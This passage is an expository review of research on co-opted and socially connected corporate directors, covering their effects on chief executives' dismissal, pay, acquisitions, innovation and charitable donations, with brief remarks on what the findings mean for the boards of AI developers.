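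Finally, researchers may be counting the wrong people. Wintoki and colleagues counted every director who was not an executive. Bhagat and Bolton, and Knyazeva and colleagues, used a stricter definition that excludes directors with known business or family ties to the company. The *Chief Executive* article says the choice of definition does not change the result, but all of these definitions rely on formal facts. Suppose that only three in ten formally independent directors would stand up to the chief executive, and that raising the share of such directors on a board by 10 percentage points would raise return on assets by 1 point. Raising the share of formally independent directors by 10 points would then raise return on assets by just 0.3 points, too little for the full method of Wintoki and colleagues to detect. None of these studies can rule this out, because they did not separate directors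 who owed their seats to the chief executive, or were the chief executive's old friends, from other directors.

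## Studies of directors appointed after the chief executive took office

A simple count of independent directors doesn't distinguish those the chief executive helped to recruit from those who hired the chief executive. Coles and colleagues separated the two groups, using data on S&P 1500 companies from 1996 to 2010. They call a director co-opted if he or she joined the board after the current chief executive took office, whether or not the director is formally independent. They reason that the chief executive probably had some say in choosing such a director, who may feel loyal in return.

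### How to measure co-option

Co-option is the number of co-opted directors divided by the size of the board. Non-co-opted independence is the share of the board that consists of independent directors who were there before the chief executive took office. Here is a board with ten seats:

| | Joined under the current chief executive | Joined earlier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 | 3 | 7 |
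| Not independent | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Independence is 0.7, because seven of the ten directors are independent, so the board easily meets the listing rule that a majority must be. Co-option is 0.5, because five of the ten joined under the current chief executive. Non-co-opted independence is 0.3, because only three of the independent directors joined before the chief executive took office. If only those three were willing to challenge the chief executive, the other seven could outvote them.

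This invented board is close to the average in the data, which was 0.69 for independence, 0.47 for co-option and 0.34 for non-co-opted independence. Independence and co-option were almost uncorrelated (−0.07), so knowing a board's formal independence barely helps predict how many of its members joined under the current chief executive.

Co-option rises with a chief executive's tenure. Coles and colleagues found that the share of independent directors stayed about the same during that tenure, while new independent directors gradually replaced the old ones. When a new chief executive takes over, the number of co-opted directors returns to zero. If the ten-seat company changed chief executives, its non-co-opted independence would rise from 0.3 to 0.7, even though it would have the same seven independent directors.

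A director who arrived last year probably has less influence than one who has served for a decade, so Coles and colleagues also used a tenure-weighted version of the measure. It divides the total years served by co-opted directors by the total years served by all directors. If the five co-opted directors in the example had served two years each and the other five had served eight years each, tenure-weighted co-option would be 10 divided by 50, or 0.2.

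### Dismissals, pay and investment

To study dismissals, Coles and colleagues estimated an equation of this form:

ln[P / (1 − P)] = α₀ + α₁(C × R) + α₂R + α₃C + other factors

P is the probability that the company forces out its chief executive in a given year, C is co-option, and R is the company's share return over the past year minus the market's. Good returns protect chief executives, so α₂ should be negative. If co-opted boards pay less attention to returns, α₁ should be positive and offset part of α₂. The other factors include the board's independence, the chief executive's tenure and whether the chief executive also chairs the board. The equation compares each company with itself over time.

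The estimate of α₁ was about 2.0 and highly significant. At average co-option, the sensitivity of dismissal to returns was −1.331, so each percentage point of lower return raised the chance of dismissal by about 1.3%. When co-option was one standard deviation higher (0.32, or about three more seats in ten), the sensitivity was only −0.476. When every director was co-opted, it was −0.092, so dismissal was almost unrelated to returns.

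These changes are relative to a small average chance of forced departure, which was 2.5% a year in the data. From that base, a return 10 percentage points lower would raise the chance to about 2.8% on a board with average co-option and to about 2.6% on the more co-opted board. The board's overall independence had no detectable effect on how strongly the chance of forced departure depended on returns.

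Chief executives with more co-opted boards also earned more. A rise of one standard deviation in co-option was associated with 7% higher pay, or about $345,000 a year. Coles and colleagues found no sign that the extra pay was compensation for bearing more risk. The average chief executive's wealth changed by $789,000 for every 1% change in the share price, and this figure was about 12% lower with one standard deviation more co-option. The difference was not quite significant, but it became significant at the weakest conventional level when the researchers weighted co-option by tenure.

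The effect on investment was small. Companies spent an average of 5.2% of their assets a year on buildings, equipment and the like, and a one-standard-deviation increase in co-option raised this to about 5.4%. The result disappeared when Coles and colleagues compared companies with others in their industry instead of with themselves over time. They also could not tell whether the extra spending was wasteful. They mention that Pan and co-authors found that investors reacted worse to a company's acquisitions the longer its chief executive had served, and that this worsening was related to the chief executive's control of the board.

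Coles and colleagues then checked whether formal independence makes a co-opted director a better monitor, and found no evidence that it does. On boards with more co-opted independent directors, the chief executive's dismissal depended less on returns, and the chief executive's pay was higher and less sensitive to performance. Co-opted directors who were not independent were also associated with a weaker link between returns and dismissal, but had no detectable effect on pay. Their effect is harder to measure, however, because the average board had few of them.

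Independent directors who had arrived before the chief executive showed the opposite pattern. A ten-percentage-point higher share of them on the board was associated with about 2% lower pay for the chief executive and a stronger link between returns and dismissal. This adds little evidence to the first result, because both measures mostly capture the same replacement of old directors by new ones. Overall independence hardly changes during a chief executive's tenure, so a board that gains a co-opted independent director has usually lost one who was there earlier.

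### A test using the 2002 listing rules

Companies that pay generously might have co-opted boards for some unrelated reason. To address this, Coles and colleagues used the 2002 exchange rules that required a majority of independent directors. Companies without such a majority mostly complied by appointing new directors, and any who joined under the sitting chief executive were co-opted by definition.

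A ten-seat board might have four independent directors and two members who joined under the current chief executive. To comply with an independence rule, the company replaces two long-serving insiders with two new independent directors. Independence rises from 0.4 to 0.6, but co-option also rises, from 0.2 to 0.4. If co-option weakens monitoring, its increase could offset some of the benefit of greater independence.

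The difficulty is that the reforms changed much else at the same time, including the rules for board committees and for certifying accounts. Coles and colleagues used the companies that already had independent majorities to estimate the effect of these other changes. They assumed that the measured relation between co-option and, say, pay was made up as follows:

| | Before the rules | After the rules |
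|---|---|---|
| Companies that already complied | True effect + bias A | True effect + bias A + other reforms |
| Companies that had to change | True effect + bias B | True effect + other reforms |

They assumed that the rules, not the companies' own preferences, determined co-option in the last cell, so that cell should contain no bias. The difference between the two cells in the top row gives the effect of the other reforms, and subtracting it from the last cell leaves the true effect. Suppose the relation was 0.30 before and 0.25 after at companies that already complied, and 0.15 after at those that had to change. The other reforms then account for −0.05, and the true effect is 0.20 (0.15 plus 0.05).

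| Outcome | Main estimate | Estimate using the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening of the link between returns and dismissal (α₁) | 2.00 | 8.92 (significant only at the 10% level) |
| Pay (in logarithms) | 0.23 | 0.84 (significant at the 1% level) |
| Pay-performance sensitivity ($ thousands) | −285 | +836 (not significant) |
| Investment (share of assets) | 0.006 | 0.010 (not significant) |

The pay result held up well. The evidence for the dismissal result was weaker, because chance alone would produce a result that strong up to one time in ten. The estimate for pay-performance sensitivity changed sign, but neither the earlier nor the later estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero.

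The new estimates are also suspiciously large. The one for pay implies that a one-standard-deviation increase in co-option would raise the chief executive's pay by about 30%, compared with 7% in the main analysis. This may be partly because the method attributes all co-option at the affected companies between 2002 and 2010 to the rules. Much of it must have had other causes, such as directors retiring or a new chief executive taking over in 2006. The test strengthens the evidence that co-option raises pay, but it doesn't reliably show by how much.

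### Problems with the dismissal result

Coles and colleagues counted a departure as forced if the chief executive was under 60. A 55-year-old who left to run a bigger company counts as fired, while a 61-year-old fired by the board does not. Their overall rate of forced departures, 2.5%, lies between the 1.9% and 3.0% found in two other studies, but a similar rate doesn't show that they classified individual departures correctly. If younger chief executives with co-opted boards more often leave by choice, their departures would have little to do with share returns, and their boards would look lax in the data even if they were strict.

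Another reason for doubt is that co-option itself has a positive coefficient in the equation, with α₃ at about 3.8, so its total effect on the left-hand side is 3.8 + 2.0R. This is negative only if the company's shares did about 190 percentage points worse than the market. At any realistic return, departures were more common at companies with more co-opted boards. For a company whose shares had lagged the market by 30 points, one standard deviation more co-option multiplied the odds of a departure by about 2.8. Coles and colleagues had predicted that chief executives with co-opted boards would be less likely to lose their jobs after poor results. They found that departures at these companies depended less on results, which does not mean that departures after poor results were less likely.

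Much of this is probably due to how co-option changes over time. The count starts again under each new chief executive, so within any one company, co-option tends to be high in the year a chief executive leaves. The equation controls for the chief executive's tenure, which should remove some of the problem but perhaps not all of it, because co-option doesn't grow by the same amount every year.

The main dismissal result also rests on only 2,152 of nearly 19,000 yearly observations. The method compares each company with itself over time, so it has to drop companies that never forced out a chief executive during the period. The companies with the most compliant boards may be among them. Coles and colleagues got very similar results from a much larger sample when they compared companies within the same industry, but that comparison doesn't remove lasting differences between companies.

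The chief executive's tenure is the hardest thing to separate from co-option. In the bargaining model, a board that has watched a chief executive succeed for ten years should react less to one bad year, even if the directors feel no loyalty. When Coles and colleagues removed the part of co-option that tenure could predict, the dismissal effect remained but was significant only at the 10% level. It was no longer significant when they also let other features of the board affect the link between returns and dismissal, although it remained significant in the same test when they weighted co-option by the directors' years of service.

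They also replaced co-option with tenure in the analysis. Longer tenure weakened the link between returns and dismissal, as co-option had, but it had no relation to pay. Tenure could therefore plausibly explain the dismissal result but is unlikely to explain the pay result. Directors' inexperience seems a less likely explanation for either result, since controlling for how long they had served made little difference.

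Even a correctly identified dismissal may not indicate good monitoring. Von Meyerinck, Romer and Schmid (2023) found that shareholders later withheld more votes from outside directors connected to a chief executive's forced departure, but only if the departure was related to a governance failure by the board. Investors apparently regard some dismissals as evidence that the directors let a problem grow for too long.

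### Who chooses the new directors

A director's start date is only a rough guide to whether the chief executive chose them. Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, used a more direct measure, counting the chief executive as involved if they sat on the nominating committee or if the company had no such committee. Companies where the chief executive was involved appointed fewer independent directors and more "gray" outsiders, who are not employees but have a conflict of interest. When these companies did appoint an independent director, their share price reacted less favorably than at other companies. The 1998 working paper also reported that independent directors appointed with the chief executive's involvement were more likely to sit on many other boards, which would leave them less time to monitor.

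This measure is of little use today because the exchanges now require independent nominating committees. Coles and colleagues calculated that the share of companies whose chief executive was involved in nominating directors fell from about 54% in 1998 to 1.9% in 2010. In their data, the measure had no relation to dismissals or pay, and its correlation with co-option was only 0.11.

Chief executives can still take part in choosing directors when they are not on the nominating committee. Ferri and colleagues give the example of the computer company Hewlett-Packard, which investors heavily criticized in 2011. Its nominating committee had let the new chief executive, Leo Apotheker, sit on a temporary committee to look for directors, and that committee selected four people with professional ties to him.

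Ferri and colleagues considered two reasons why a board might accept the chief executive's candidates. The chief executive might know impressive people whom the other directors could not reach, or might want loyal directors and have the power to get them. The evidence gives little support to the first. Only about a fifth of the candidates recommended by executives had been chief executives of listed companies. The share was similar for candidates recommended by independent directors, but a third for those found by search firms. About half of the executives' candidates had never sat on a board, and investors did not react to news of their appointment.

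The second reason fits better. The chief executive also chaired the board at 53% of the companies that appointed an executive's candidate, compared with 40% to 42% of the others. Among candidates with a direct professional connection to anyone on the board, 84% of executives' candidates were directly connected to the chief executive, compared with 49% of independent directors' candidates. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because independent directors' candidates were more likely to have a direct connection to the board at all (42% against 30%). Multiplying the two sets of figures gives the share of all candidates with a direct connection to the chief executive, which was about 25% for executives' candidates, 21% for independent directors' candidates and 18% for search firms' candidates. Ferri and colleagues had no data on friendships, so the true gap could be larger.

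Women made up 24% of the candidates proposed by executives, compared with 30% of those proposed by independent directors and 38% of those proposed by search firms. Ferri and colleagues suggest that chief executives may be avoiding women because boards with more women monitor more closely, or, more simply, that male chief executives mostly know other men. When the chief executive was a woman, 40% of executives' candidates were women, which favors the simpler explanation, though there were few such cases.

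Ferri and colleagues studied how these directors behaved after joining by looking at shareholder votes on their re-election. Shareholders tend to oppose directors who side with management against them. Of the directors put forward by executives, 20% had more than 20% of votes cast against them at least once, compared with 14% of those put forward by independent directors and 8% of those put forward by search firms. On the boards where these people had served earlier, the three groups had faced almost equal opposition. This suggests that the groups were similar to begin with, and that how the directors got their seats affected how they behaved.

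The evidence is stronger for search firms than for chief executives. After controlling for company characteristics, Ferri and colleagues found significantly less opposition to search firms' candidates than to either executives' or independent directors' candidates. They do not report that those two groups still differed from each other under the same controls. The comparison with earlier boards also excludes candidates who had never served on a board before, including about half of the executives' candidates.

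Many disclosures are also missing. In 2004, the disclosure rule's first year, companies named the source for 40% of the new directors in a sample, and omissions became more common after that. The Securities and Exchange Commission has done little to enforce the rule, and a company that breaks it only has to correct the omission. Companies that disclosed some sources but not others were 5.7 percentage points more likely to omit the source when the new director had a direct connection to the chief executive. Ferri and colleagues think they would have found larger differences if every company had complied.

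These figures are a problem for the idea of co-option. Almost every new director joins under a sitting chief executive and is therefore co-opted, yet executives recommended only a fifth of the new directors whose source is known. Unless executives recommended many more whose source is unknown, somebody else suggested most co-opted directors. The chief executive may still have approved them, or they may have become loyal after working with the chief executive for a few years. If neither is true of most co-opted directors, loyalty is less likely to explain the results of Coles and colleagues.

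A recommendation from inside the company is not necessarily a bad sign. Lalanne (2018), in *Social Networks and Job Referrals in Recruitment*, studied large US companies from 2004 to 2008 and found that referred directors were 10.5 percentage points more likely than others to have a professional tie to a sitting board member. They were no more likely to share a university, military service or a leisure activity with one. People who have worked with a candidate know things that an interview wouldn't reveal, and Walkling and his co-authors argue that boards can add value by appointing through such networks. The same knowledge would also help a chief executive choose someone who won't cause trouble.

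Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2012), in *Hiring Cheerleaders*, studied financial analysts who became independent directors of companies they had previously covered. Analysts at banks and brokers advise investors on whether to buy a company's shares. Of the recommendations made by analysts who later joined a board, 82.0% were to buy, compared with 56.9% for all other analysts. The future directors were also relatively poor at their jobs as analysts, so better judgment does not explain their optimism. Their optimism was strongest when the company had the most to gain from it.

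Cohen and colleagues also found that after these appointments the companies managed their earnings more, using accounting choices to make profits look better, and then performed poorly. The appointments may not have caused this, since a company that expects trouble has more reason to want a sympathetic board. Few directors are former analysts, so the study can't show how common such appointments are. It does show that some companies choose directors who already think well of them, and a list of forbidden ties would not exclude them.

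### Later research on co-opted boards

Core, Holthausen and Larcker, whose work Coles and colleagues cite, found a similar pattern in chief executives' pay in 1982–1984, which was higher at companies where new outside directors made up more of the board. This is useful support because the data come from long before the 2002 rules.

A better test of loyalty is a decision that the board makes itself and that could cost the chief executive money. Huang, Lim and Ng (2019), in *Not clawing the hand that feeds you*, studied clawbacks, which are provisions that let a company recover pay from executives, usually after it has had to correct its accounts. In 2,900 yearly observations from 2007 to 2013, when clawbacks were voluntary, boards were less likely to adopt one when more of their members were co-opted. The relation was stronger when at least one co-opted director sat on the pay committee, and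 at companies that had corrected their accounts before, where a clawback was more likely to matter.

All the companies in their main analysis adopted a clawback at some point during those years, so the finding is that co-opted boards took longer to do it. Adopting one was also little threat, since Huang and colleagues cite a study of 242 companies that corrected their accounts after adopting a clawback, and only three of them recovered any pay. If co-opted directors were slow to adopt a provision that companies rarely used, they may be slower still to take a step that would hurt the chief executive. But they may also have been slow because they thought clawbacks were pointless.

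Other researchers have since linked co-option to many outcomes, not all of them unfavorable. Cassell and co-authors found in 2018 that companies with co-opted audit committees misstated their accounts more often. Baghdadi and co-authors found in 2020 that companies with more co-opted boards had a higher risk of default, and Zaman and co-authors found in 2021 that they had more corporate misconduct. However, Chaivisuttangkun and Jiraporn found in 2021 that companies with more co-opted directors carried less risk during the 2008 financial crisis.

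Most of this research covers US companies over overlapping years, and many of the studies use the same 2002 rules to establish causation. If those rules affected companies in a way that Coles and colleagues missed, the later studies could share the mistake. Evidence from other countries is therefore more useful. Yang and co-authors studied Australian pension funds in 2023 and found that only independent directors who were not co-opted were associated with better returns and lower fees for members.

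Co-option is also less informative at companies, including some AI developers, whose founder has always been chief executive. Every director who joined after the founder counts as co-opted, so the measure cannot distinguish a board of the founder's friends from one that outside investors chose.

### Co-opted boards and innovation

The clearest evidence in favor of co-opted boards comes from patents. In *The bright side of co-opted boards*, Nguyen, Vu and Yin (2021) studied 1,709 US companies from 1996 to 2009. For a typical company, one more co-opted director was associated with 0.19 more patents a year and slightly more citations of its patents from other inventors. The association came mainly from co-opted directors who were formally independent. For co-opted directors as a whole, it was weaker and depended on the measure and controls used.

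Nguyen and colleagues also found that companies with more co-opted independent directors were less likely to link the chief executive's job and pay to performance. This repeats the central finding of Coles and colleagues, though on largely the same companies and years. Coles and colleagues regard the weaker link as weak monitoring, but Nguyen and colleagues argue that it can be good policy, because research projects often fail and a chief executive who expects to be fired for a failure will avoid them. In their view, a board that tolerates early failures and rewards long-term success encourages the chief executive to take the risk.

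Suppose a research project costs $50 million and has a 30% chance of earning $300 million. Its expected profit is $40 million (30% of $300 million, minus $50 million), so shareholders should want it. But if the board dismisses chief executives whose projects fail, approving the project gives the chief executive a 70% chance of losing the job, so the chief executive will probably turn it down. A loyal board that kept the chief executive either way would get a better result for shareholders.

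But the same board would also keep a chief executive whose projects were bad from the start. Patent counts can't show how often this happens, because they measure what the research produced, not whether it was worth the money. Harris and co-authors found in 2019 that companies with co-opted directors spent too much on inefficient research projects, but Coles and colleagues had some preliminary evidence that co-option went with a higher Tobin's q at companies that depend heavily on research or company-specific knowledge. Co-option may therefore help shareholders at some companies and hurt them at others.

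AI developers are research companies, so the argument for tolerant boards applies to them more than to most companies. But the argument depends on the people who gain from a risky project also being the ones who lose if it fails. Shareholders who lose $50 million on failed research also had a chance at the $300 million. People harmed by an unsafe model may have had no such chance, and a board that is slow to react to bad results could also be slow to react to that harm.

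## Studies of social and professional ties between directors and chief executives

A director's start date does not show whether the director already knew the chief executive. Someone who joined the board long before the chief executive took office may be an old friend. Some researchers have therefore looked for social ties, which the exchanges' lists do not forbid. These are links outside the company, such as a shared school, past employer, club or charity.

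### Finding ties in biographies

Researchers look for ties by comparing the biographies of directors and chief executives, since they can't ask thousands of directors who their friends are. Many use BoardEx, a commercial database that collects people's jobs, board seats, degrees and charity positions from company filings, press releases and newspapers. Researchers may record a tie if the same organization appears in the biographies of a director and a chief executive.

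Studies define ties differently. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, collected data by hand on whether a director and a chief executive shared a university, military service, a region of origin, an academic discipline or an industry. They reasoned that people get on more easily with people like themselves, but two people could share several of these traits without ever having met.

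Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, looked for places where directors and chief executives could have met, using BoardEx data on 2,083 S&P 1500 companies from 2000 to 2007.

| Kind of tie | What it required | Share of directors with one in a given year |
|---|---|---|
| Current employment | Both serve at the same other company, usually on its board | 1.3% |
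| Past employment | Both served at the same other company in the past | 9.2% |
| Education | Both attended the same school and graduated within a year of each other | 0.5% |
| Other activities | Both are officers or directors of the same club, charity or similar body | 7.4% |

About 16% of directors had at least one tie to the chief executive. Very few ties came from schools, so the results mostly concern former colleagues and people who sit on the same charity boards. Fracassi and Tate did not count ordinary members of large organizations such as the Boy Scouts of America, because they may never meet. But BoardEx lacked the start date for 53% of roles in charities and similar organizations, so Fracassi and Tate could not require that the director and chief executive had served at the same time.

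In 2001, an unusually high 56% of Citigroup's directors had a tie to its chief executive, Sanford Weill. Fracassi and Tate list these ties in an appendix. One director ran AT&T while Weill sat on AT&T's board, so each man was supposed to monitor the other. Both also helped govern Carnegie Hall. Even so, the director counts as independent at Citigroup in the data.

### Pay and dismissal

Hwang and Kim studied the Fortune 100, a list of the largest US companies, from 1996 to 2005. By the usual test, 87% of the boards had a majority of independent directors. That share fell to 62% when directors with social ties to the chief executive no longer counted as independent. About 29% of the boards that passed the usual test therefore failed the stricter one.

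Cardinal Health, a drug distributor, had 13 directors in 2000, and 10 were independent by the usual test. One of the 10 came from the chief executive's home town, had attended the same university and had given the chief executive's son a job. Another had attended the same university and studied the same subject as the chief executive. Hwang and Kim found ties for three more, which left five directors who were both formally and socially independent.

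The 29% is a share of boards, though, not of directors, so it doesn't mean that 29% of independent directors were friends of the chief executive. If a board of 13 has seven independent directors, a single tie is enough to make the board fail the stricter test.

Having an independent majority by the usual test made no significant difference to the chief executive's pay. At companies whose boards also passed the stricter test, chief executives earned $3.3 million a year less, about a quarter of the $12.8 million average. The chief executive's job and pay also depended less on performance at companies whose boards passed only the usual test than at those whose boards passed both.

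Chief executives also received larger bonuses when the audit committee's members were formally independent but had social ties to them. Hwang and Kim think these ties may have weakened the committee's oversight of the accounts.

These comparisons are between companies that chose their own boards. A complicated company might have to pay its chief executive more and also want a friendlier board. Hwang and Kim reply that the extra pay at companies with socially tied boards was followed by worse operating performance, which would be surprising if the companies were paying for better managers. Another difficulty is that some of their five traits are also qualifications. A company may want directors who know its industry, and most of them will then share an industry with the chief executive.

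Hwang and Kim also found that socially tied directors became more common the longer a chief executive stayed. This suggests that chief executives prefer such directors. It also makes the effect of social ties hard to separate from the effect of co-option, since the new directors had something in common with the chief executive and had also joined during the chief executive's tenure.

### What happens when a connected director leaves

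Fracassi and Tate first checked which companies appoint directors with ties to the chief executive. They measured a chief executive's power mainly by counting six provisions that protect managers from shareholders. New directors had about 18% more ties to the chief executive when this count was one standard deviation higher. The estimate fell by about a third when they compared companies within the same industry, and it was not significant when they measured power by the chief executive's tenure. Powerful chief executives seem to get directors with more ties to them, but power explains little of who is appointed, because all the factors in the analysis together accounted for at most 4% of the variation in new directors' ties.

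Fracassi and Tate then repeated the usual comparison between board independence and Tobin's q. The number of independent directors had no significant relation to Tobin's q. When they stopped counting connected directors as independent, the relation became positive, and it was clearly significant once they controlled for the year. This supports the suspicion that earlier researchers found no relation because they counted connected directors as independent. But endogeneity is as much of a problem here as in the earlier comparisons.

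To better isolate the effect of these ties, Fracassi and Tate studied departures that a company's results were unlikely to have caused. Their sample was 967 independent directors who had died, or had retired at or after the company's mandatory retirement age. Of these, 151 had a tie to the chief executive and 816 did not. The ratio of the company's market value to its book value rose about 11% after a connected director left and about 3% after an unconnected director left.

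Comparing the two groups is better than looking at the 11% alone. A company's value might rise after an old director leaves, connected or not, perhaps because the replacement has newer ideas or because share prices were rising anyway. These factors should affect both groups, so subtracting one change from the other removes them. The remaining difference is about 7%. Any explanation other than the ties would have to involve something that happens when connected directors leave but not when unconnected ones do.

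The timing of retirements might explain why a company's value rises after connected directors leave. Of the 151 connected departures, 134 were retirements, and some directors stay past the official retirement age. If a chief executive's friends stay on to help through a bad period and leave once the company recovers, its value will rise after they go even if the ties did no harm. Fracassi and Tate found no sign that a company's performance predicted retirements, but their test covered all retiring directors, most of whom had no tie to the chief executive, so it could easily miss a pattern among the few who did.

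Deaths are better evidence because companies don't choose when they happen, but only 17 of the directors who died were connected. The difference between the deaths of connected and unconnected directors was about 6%, in the same direction as the main result, but it was not statistically significant. The main result was itself significant only at the 10% level, although it was significant at the 5% level when measured over a shorter period.

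Connected directors also sat on more boards than unconnected ones (1.7 on average, compared with 1.5) and were more likely to have worked in finance. Some of the gain after a connected director leaves could come from replacing a busy director with one who has more time, rather than from the loss of the tie.

The gain was about 10% at companies where shareholders had weak rights and about 4%, which was not statistically significant, at companies where they had strong rights. Fracassi and Tate suggest that strong shareholders can make up for a weak board. This is plausible, but the difference between the two gains was not statistically significant.

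### Acquisitions, and the case for friendly boards

If connected directors are reluctant to say no, their companies should make more bad acquisitions. Fracassi and Tate found that a company was more likely to bid for another when more of its independent directors were connected. An increase of one standard deviation in connected directors raised the odds of a bid by about 15%. When a bid was worth at least a tenth of the bidder's market value, the bidder's shares fell by an average of 0.81% over the three days around the announcement at companies with many connected directors and rose by 0.15% at the others. This difference was significant only at the 10% level.

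The average bid by a company with many connected directors lost its shareholders $473 million, $354 million more than the average bid by other companies. The other companies' bids therefore lost $119 million on average, even though their average percentage change was slightly positive. This can happen because a few very large companies dominate an average in dollars, so the percentages are a better guide to the typical deal.

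Lee's (2012) working paper, *Social Networks, Risk Taking, and Firm Value*, used the same database and four kinds of tie for 2000 to 2010 but found that connected companies made fewer acquisitions. Lee counted only completed deals that changed control of the target, and included purchases of private companies and subsidiaries, which Lee says were missing from Fracassi and Tate's sample. These differences may explain the disagreement, but nobody has shown that they do.

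The acquisitions that connected companies did make were followed by worse share price reactions and lower profits, so Lee does not conclude that ties are good for shareholders. Lee thinks that chief executives with friendly boards prefer a quiet life and avoid risks that would benefit shareholders. If weak monitoring can lead to either too many acquisitions or too few, the number of acquisitions is a poor test of monitoring. The deals' poor results are better evidence because Lee, like Fracassi and Tate, finds them.

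The best evidence in favor of ties comes from Schmidt (2009), *Costs and benefits of "friendly" boards during mergers and acquisitions*. Schmidt used 7,154 acquisitions from 1994 to 2006 to test Adams and Ferreira's theory that a chief executive will share more information with a friendly board and get better advice in return. Schmidt counted a chief executive and a director as tied if they belonged to the same club, charity or similar organization, or had received MBAs from the same business school within a year of each other.

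Schmidt gave each bidder two scores. The monitoring score was higher if, for example, the company had a lot of spare cash, or its chief executive owned little stock or was hard to remove. The advice score was higher if, for example, the company was complex, the chief executive was inexperienced or the directors had relevant expertise. A company could score high on both.

Across all acquisitions, the bidder's shares rose by 0.15% on average when the chief executive had a tie to the board and by 0.81% when there was none. Ties lowered the return by 1.38 percentage points where the monitoring score was above the median, but raised it by 1.91 points where the advice score was above the median. The benefit was slightly greater at companies that also had little need of monitoring. Schmidt (2015) reported the same pattern in the published version.

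Ties were also common in the deals with the largest gains and losses. The chief executive had a tie to the board in 64% of the acquisitions that cost the bidder's shareholders more than $1 billion and in 58% of those that gained them more than $1 billion, compared with 31% of all deals in the years of the large losses. Company size must explain part of the difference, because only a large company can gain or lose $1 billion in a few days, and companies with more connected boards were larger in Fracassi and Tate's data. Schmidt still found a strong relation after controlling for other company characteristics.

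Schmidt's results are hard to reconcile with the view that ties always do harm, since the companies that needed advice did not do worse. However, Schmidt observed neither the advice nor the monitoring, and the scores are informed guesses about what each company needed. The results give less support for putting friendly members on an AI safety committee whose main job is to check management, since ties did harm where monitoring mattered most. Still, unfriendly members would be at a disadvantage if executives told them less.

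### Ties as a source of information

Ties might also help a board choose the right chief executive. UNSW BusinessThink's *Boardroom connections*, an article from an Australian business school, describes a study by Valentine, Tani and Sharpe of 1,136 chief executives hired from outside the company between 1992 and 2018. The researchers recorded a tie only if the new chief executive had worked with one of the directors at another company. A director who has worked with a candidate may know whether the candidate is as good as they claim.

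In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, companies that hired a connected candidate earned no better returns for shareholders over the next three years than companies that hired an unconnected one. In continental Europe, companies that hired a connected candidate earned better returns. Valentine and co-authors think this is because companies there disclose less about executives' records, so a director's private knowledge is worth more. Connections made no measurable difference in Brazil, India and South Africa.

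But across all the countries, companies with connected chief executives were less profitable. The researchers suggest that outsiders are often hired to restructure a company, which temporarily lowers its profits. That doesn't explain the gap very well, because the unconnected chief executives were outsiders too. The study is also limited because it measures whether the board chose well, and a director who recommended an excellent chief executive may still be slow to admit later problems.

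Directors' ties to executives other than the chief executive may be more useful for monitoring. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Directors' Ties to Non-CEO Executives* (2019) argues that directors who know these executives socially may learn things from them that would not otherwise reach the board. This would reduce the problem Faleye described on boards where the chief executive is the only insider. Researchers who count every tie to management as a threat would miss this benefit.

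### Donations to directors' charities

A company can also create a tie by giving money to a charity that a director helps to run. Charities expect their trustees and officers to raise funds, so a large donation is a favor to the director. NYSE's limit on payments to a director's employer does not apply to charitable donations. The company has to disclose donations only if they exceed that limit, which is at least $1 million.

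*Affiliated Corporate Donations and Director Independence* (Cai, Xu and Yang, 2016) examined donations by S&P 500 companies to charities affiliated with their independent directors from 2003 to 2012. When a company gave to a director's charities, it gave about $500,000 on average, while directors earned about $200,000 a year. Chief executives at companies that made these donations earned 9.2% (about $874,000) more than other chief executives, after the study controlled for other influences on pay. In the published version, *Paying by Donating* (2021), the difference was 9.4%.

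Three other results make a coincidence less likely. Donations to charities with no link to an independent director had no relation to pay. Chief executives earned more only where the money went to charities linked to members of the pay committee. Cai and colleagues also studied directors who sat on two S&P 500 boards when only one of the companies gave to their charities. The chief executive's pay was higher at the company that gave, so a tendency for charitable directors to approve generous pay does not fully explain the pattern.

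The timing of these donations fits as well. Companies tended to start them in the year after a director joined the board and to stop in the year after the director retired. The chief executive's pay rose by $1.2 million more in the year a company started such donations than in other years, and by $1.2 million less in the year it stopped them all. But a company that starts donating has often just changed its board, and the new members may have affected pay for other reasons.

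Companies were also more likely to donate when the director had served longer than the chief executive. Researchers who study co-option would count these directors as less likely to be loyal to the chief executive. Chief executives may use donations to win them over, though long-serving directors have also had more time to ask for money. Masulis and Reza (2015), in *Agency Problems of Corporate Philanthropy*, concluded that chief executives do use company donations to strengthen their ties to independent directors.

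The evidence on dismissals is weaker. In the 2016 draft, chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs after poor share returns when the company gave to the charities of at least three independent directors. The published version calls the evidence "suggestive".

*Granting Favors* (Ofer, 2025) points out that Cai and colleagues did not check when each director was involved with each charity, so they may have counted some donations to charities that a director had already left or not yet joined. Ofer checked the dates for 300 S&P 500 companies whose giving was visible between 2014 and 2019. Half of them gave to a charity while one of their directors held a position there. Independent directors were linked to 68% of these grants. Of the 683 grants linked to independent directors of NYSE companies, only 14 were large enough for the disclosure rule to apply.

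Many of the grants were probably too small to influence anybody. The average was $273,000 but the median was only $33,000, so a few large grants account for most of the money. A company may also support a museum because both are in the same city, regardless of any director's ties to it. Ofer tested this by checking whether the company had given to the charity before the director linked them, and in about half of the cases it had not. The director's position may explain why those donations began, but many of the others began for a different reason.

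JPMorgan gave more than $3 million to the American Museum of Natural History while the museum's president sat on the bank's board. She counted as independent, and the exchange's limit on payments would not have covered the donations. She also served on the committee that oversaw the bank's risks. An investor group later alleged that her conflicts of interest had contributed to the bank's loss of billions of dollars on risky trades in 2012. This is only an allegation, but the committee's job was similar to that of a safety committee.

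### What a shared school or club measures

A tie found in the biographies of a director and a chief executive might indicate loyalty, similarity or mere acquaintance. A loyal director notices the chief executive's mistake but keeps quiet. A director with a similar background may not see the mistake, because both learned to think about the business in the same way. If the two are only acquainted, the tie may have no effect on monitoring.

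Keeping the chief executive's friends off the board would deal with loyalty but do little about similarity, since a stranger with the same training could have the same blind spots. Fracassi and Tate say they cannot tell whether connected directors knowingly go along with bad decisions or trust the chief executive too much.

Hwang and Kim's traits mostly measure similarity, whereas Fracassi and Tate's ties are better evidence that two people knew each other. Fracassi and Tate's results on company value held when they left out ties through clubs and charities, and past employment then accounted for most of the effect. Former colleagues are more likely to know each other well than people who studied in the same place. They may also owe each other something, for example if the chief executive once promoted the director. But former colleagues often think alike too, so similarity could still explain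 the effect.

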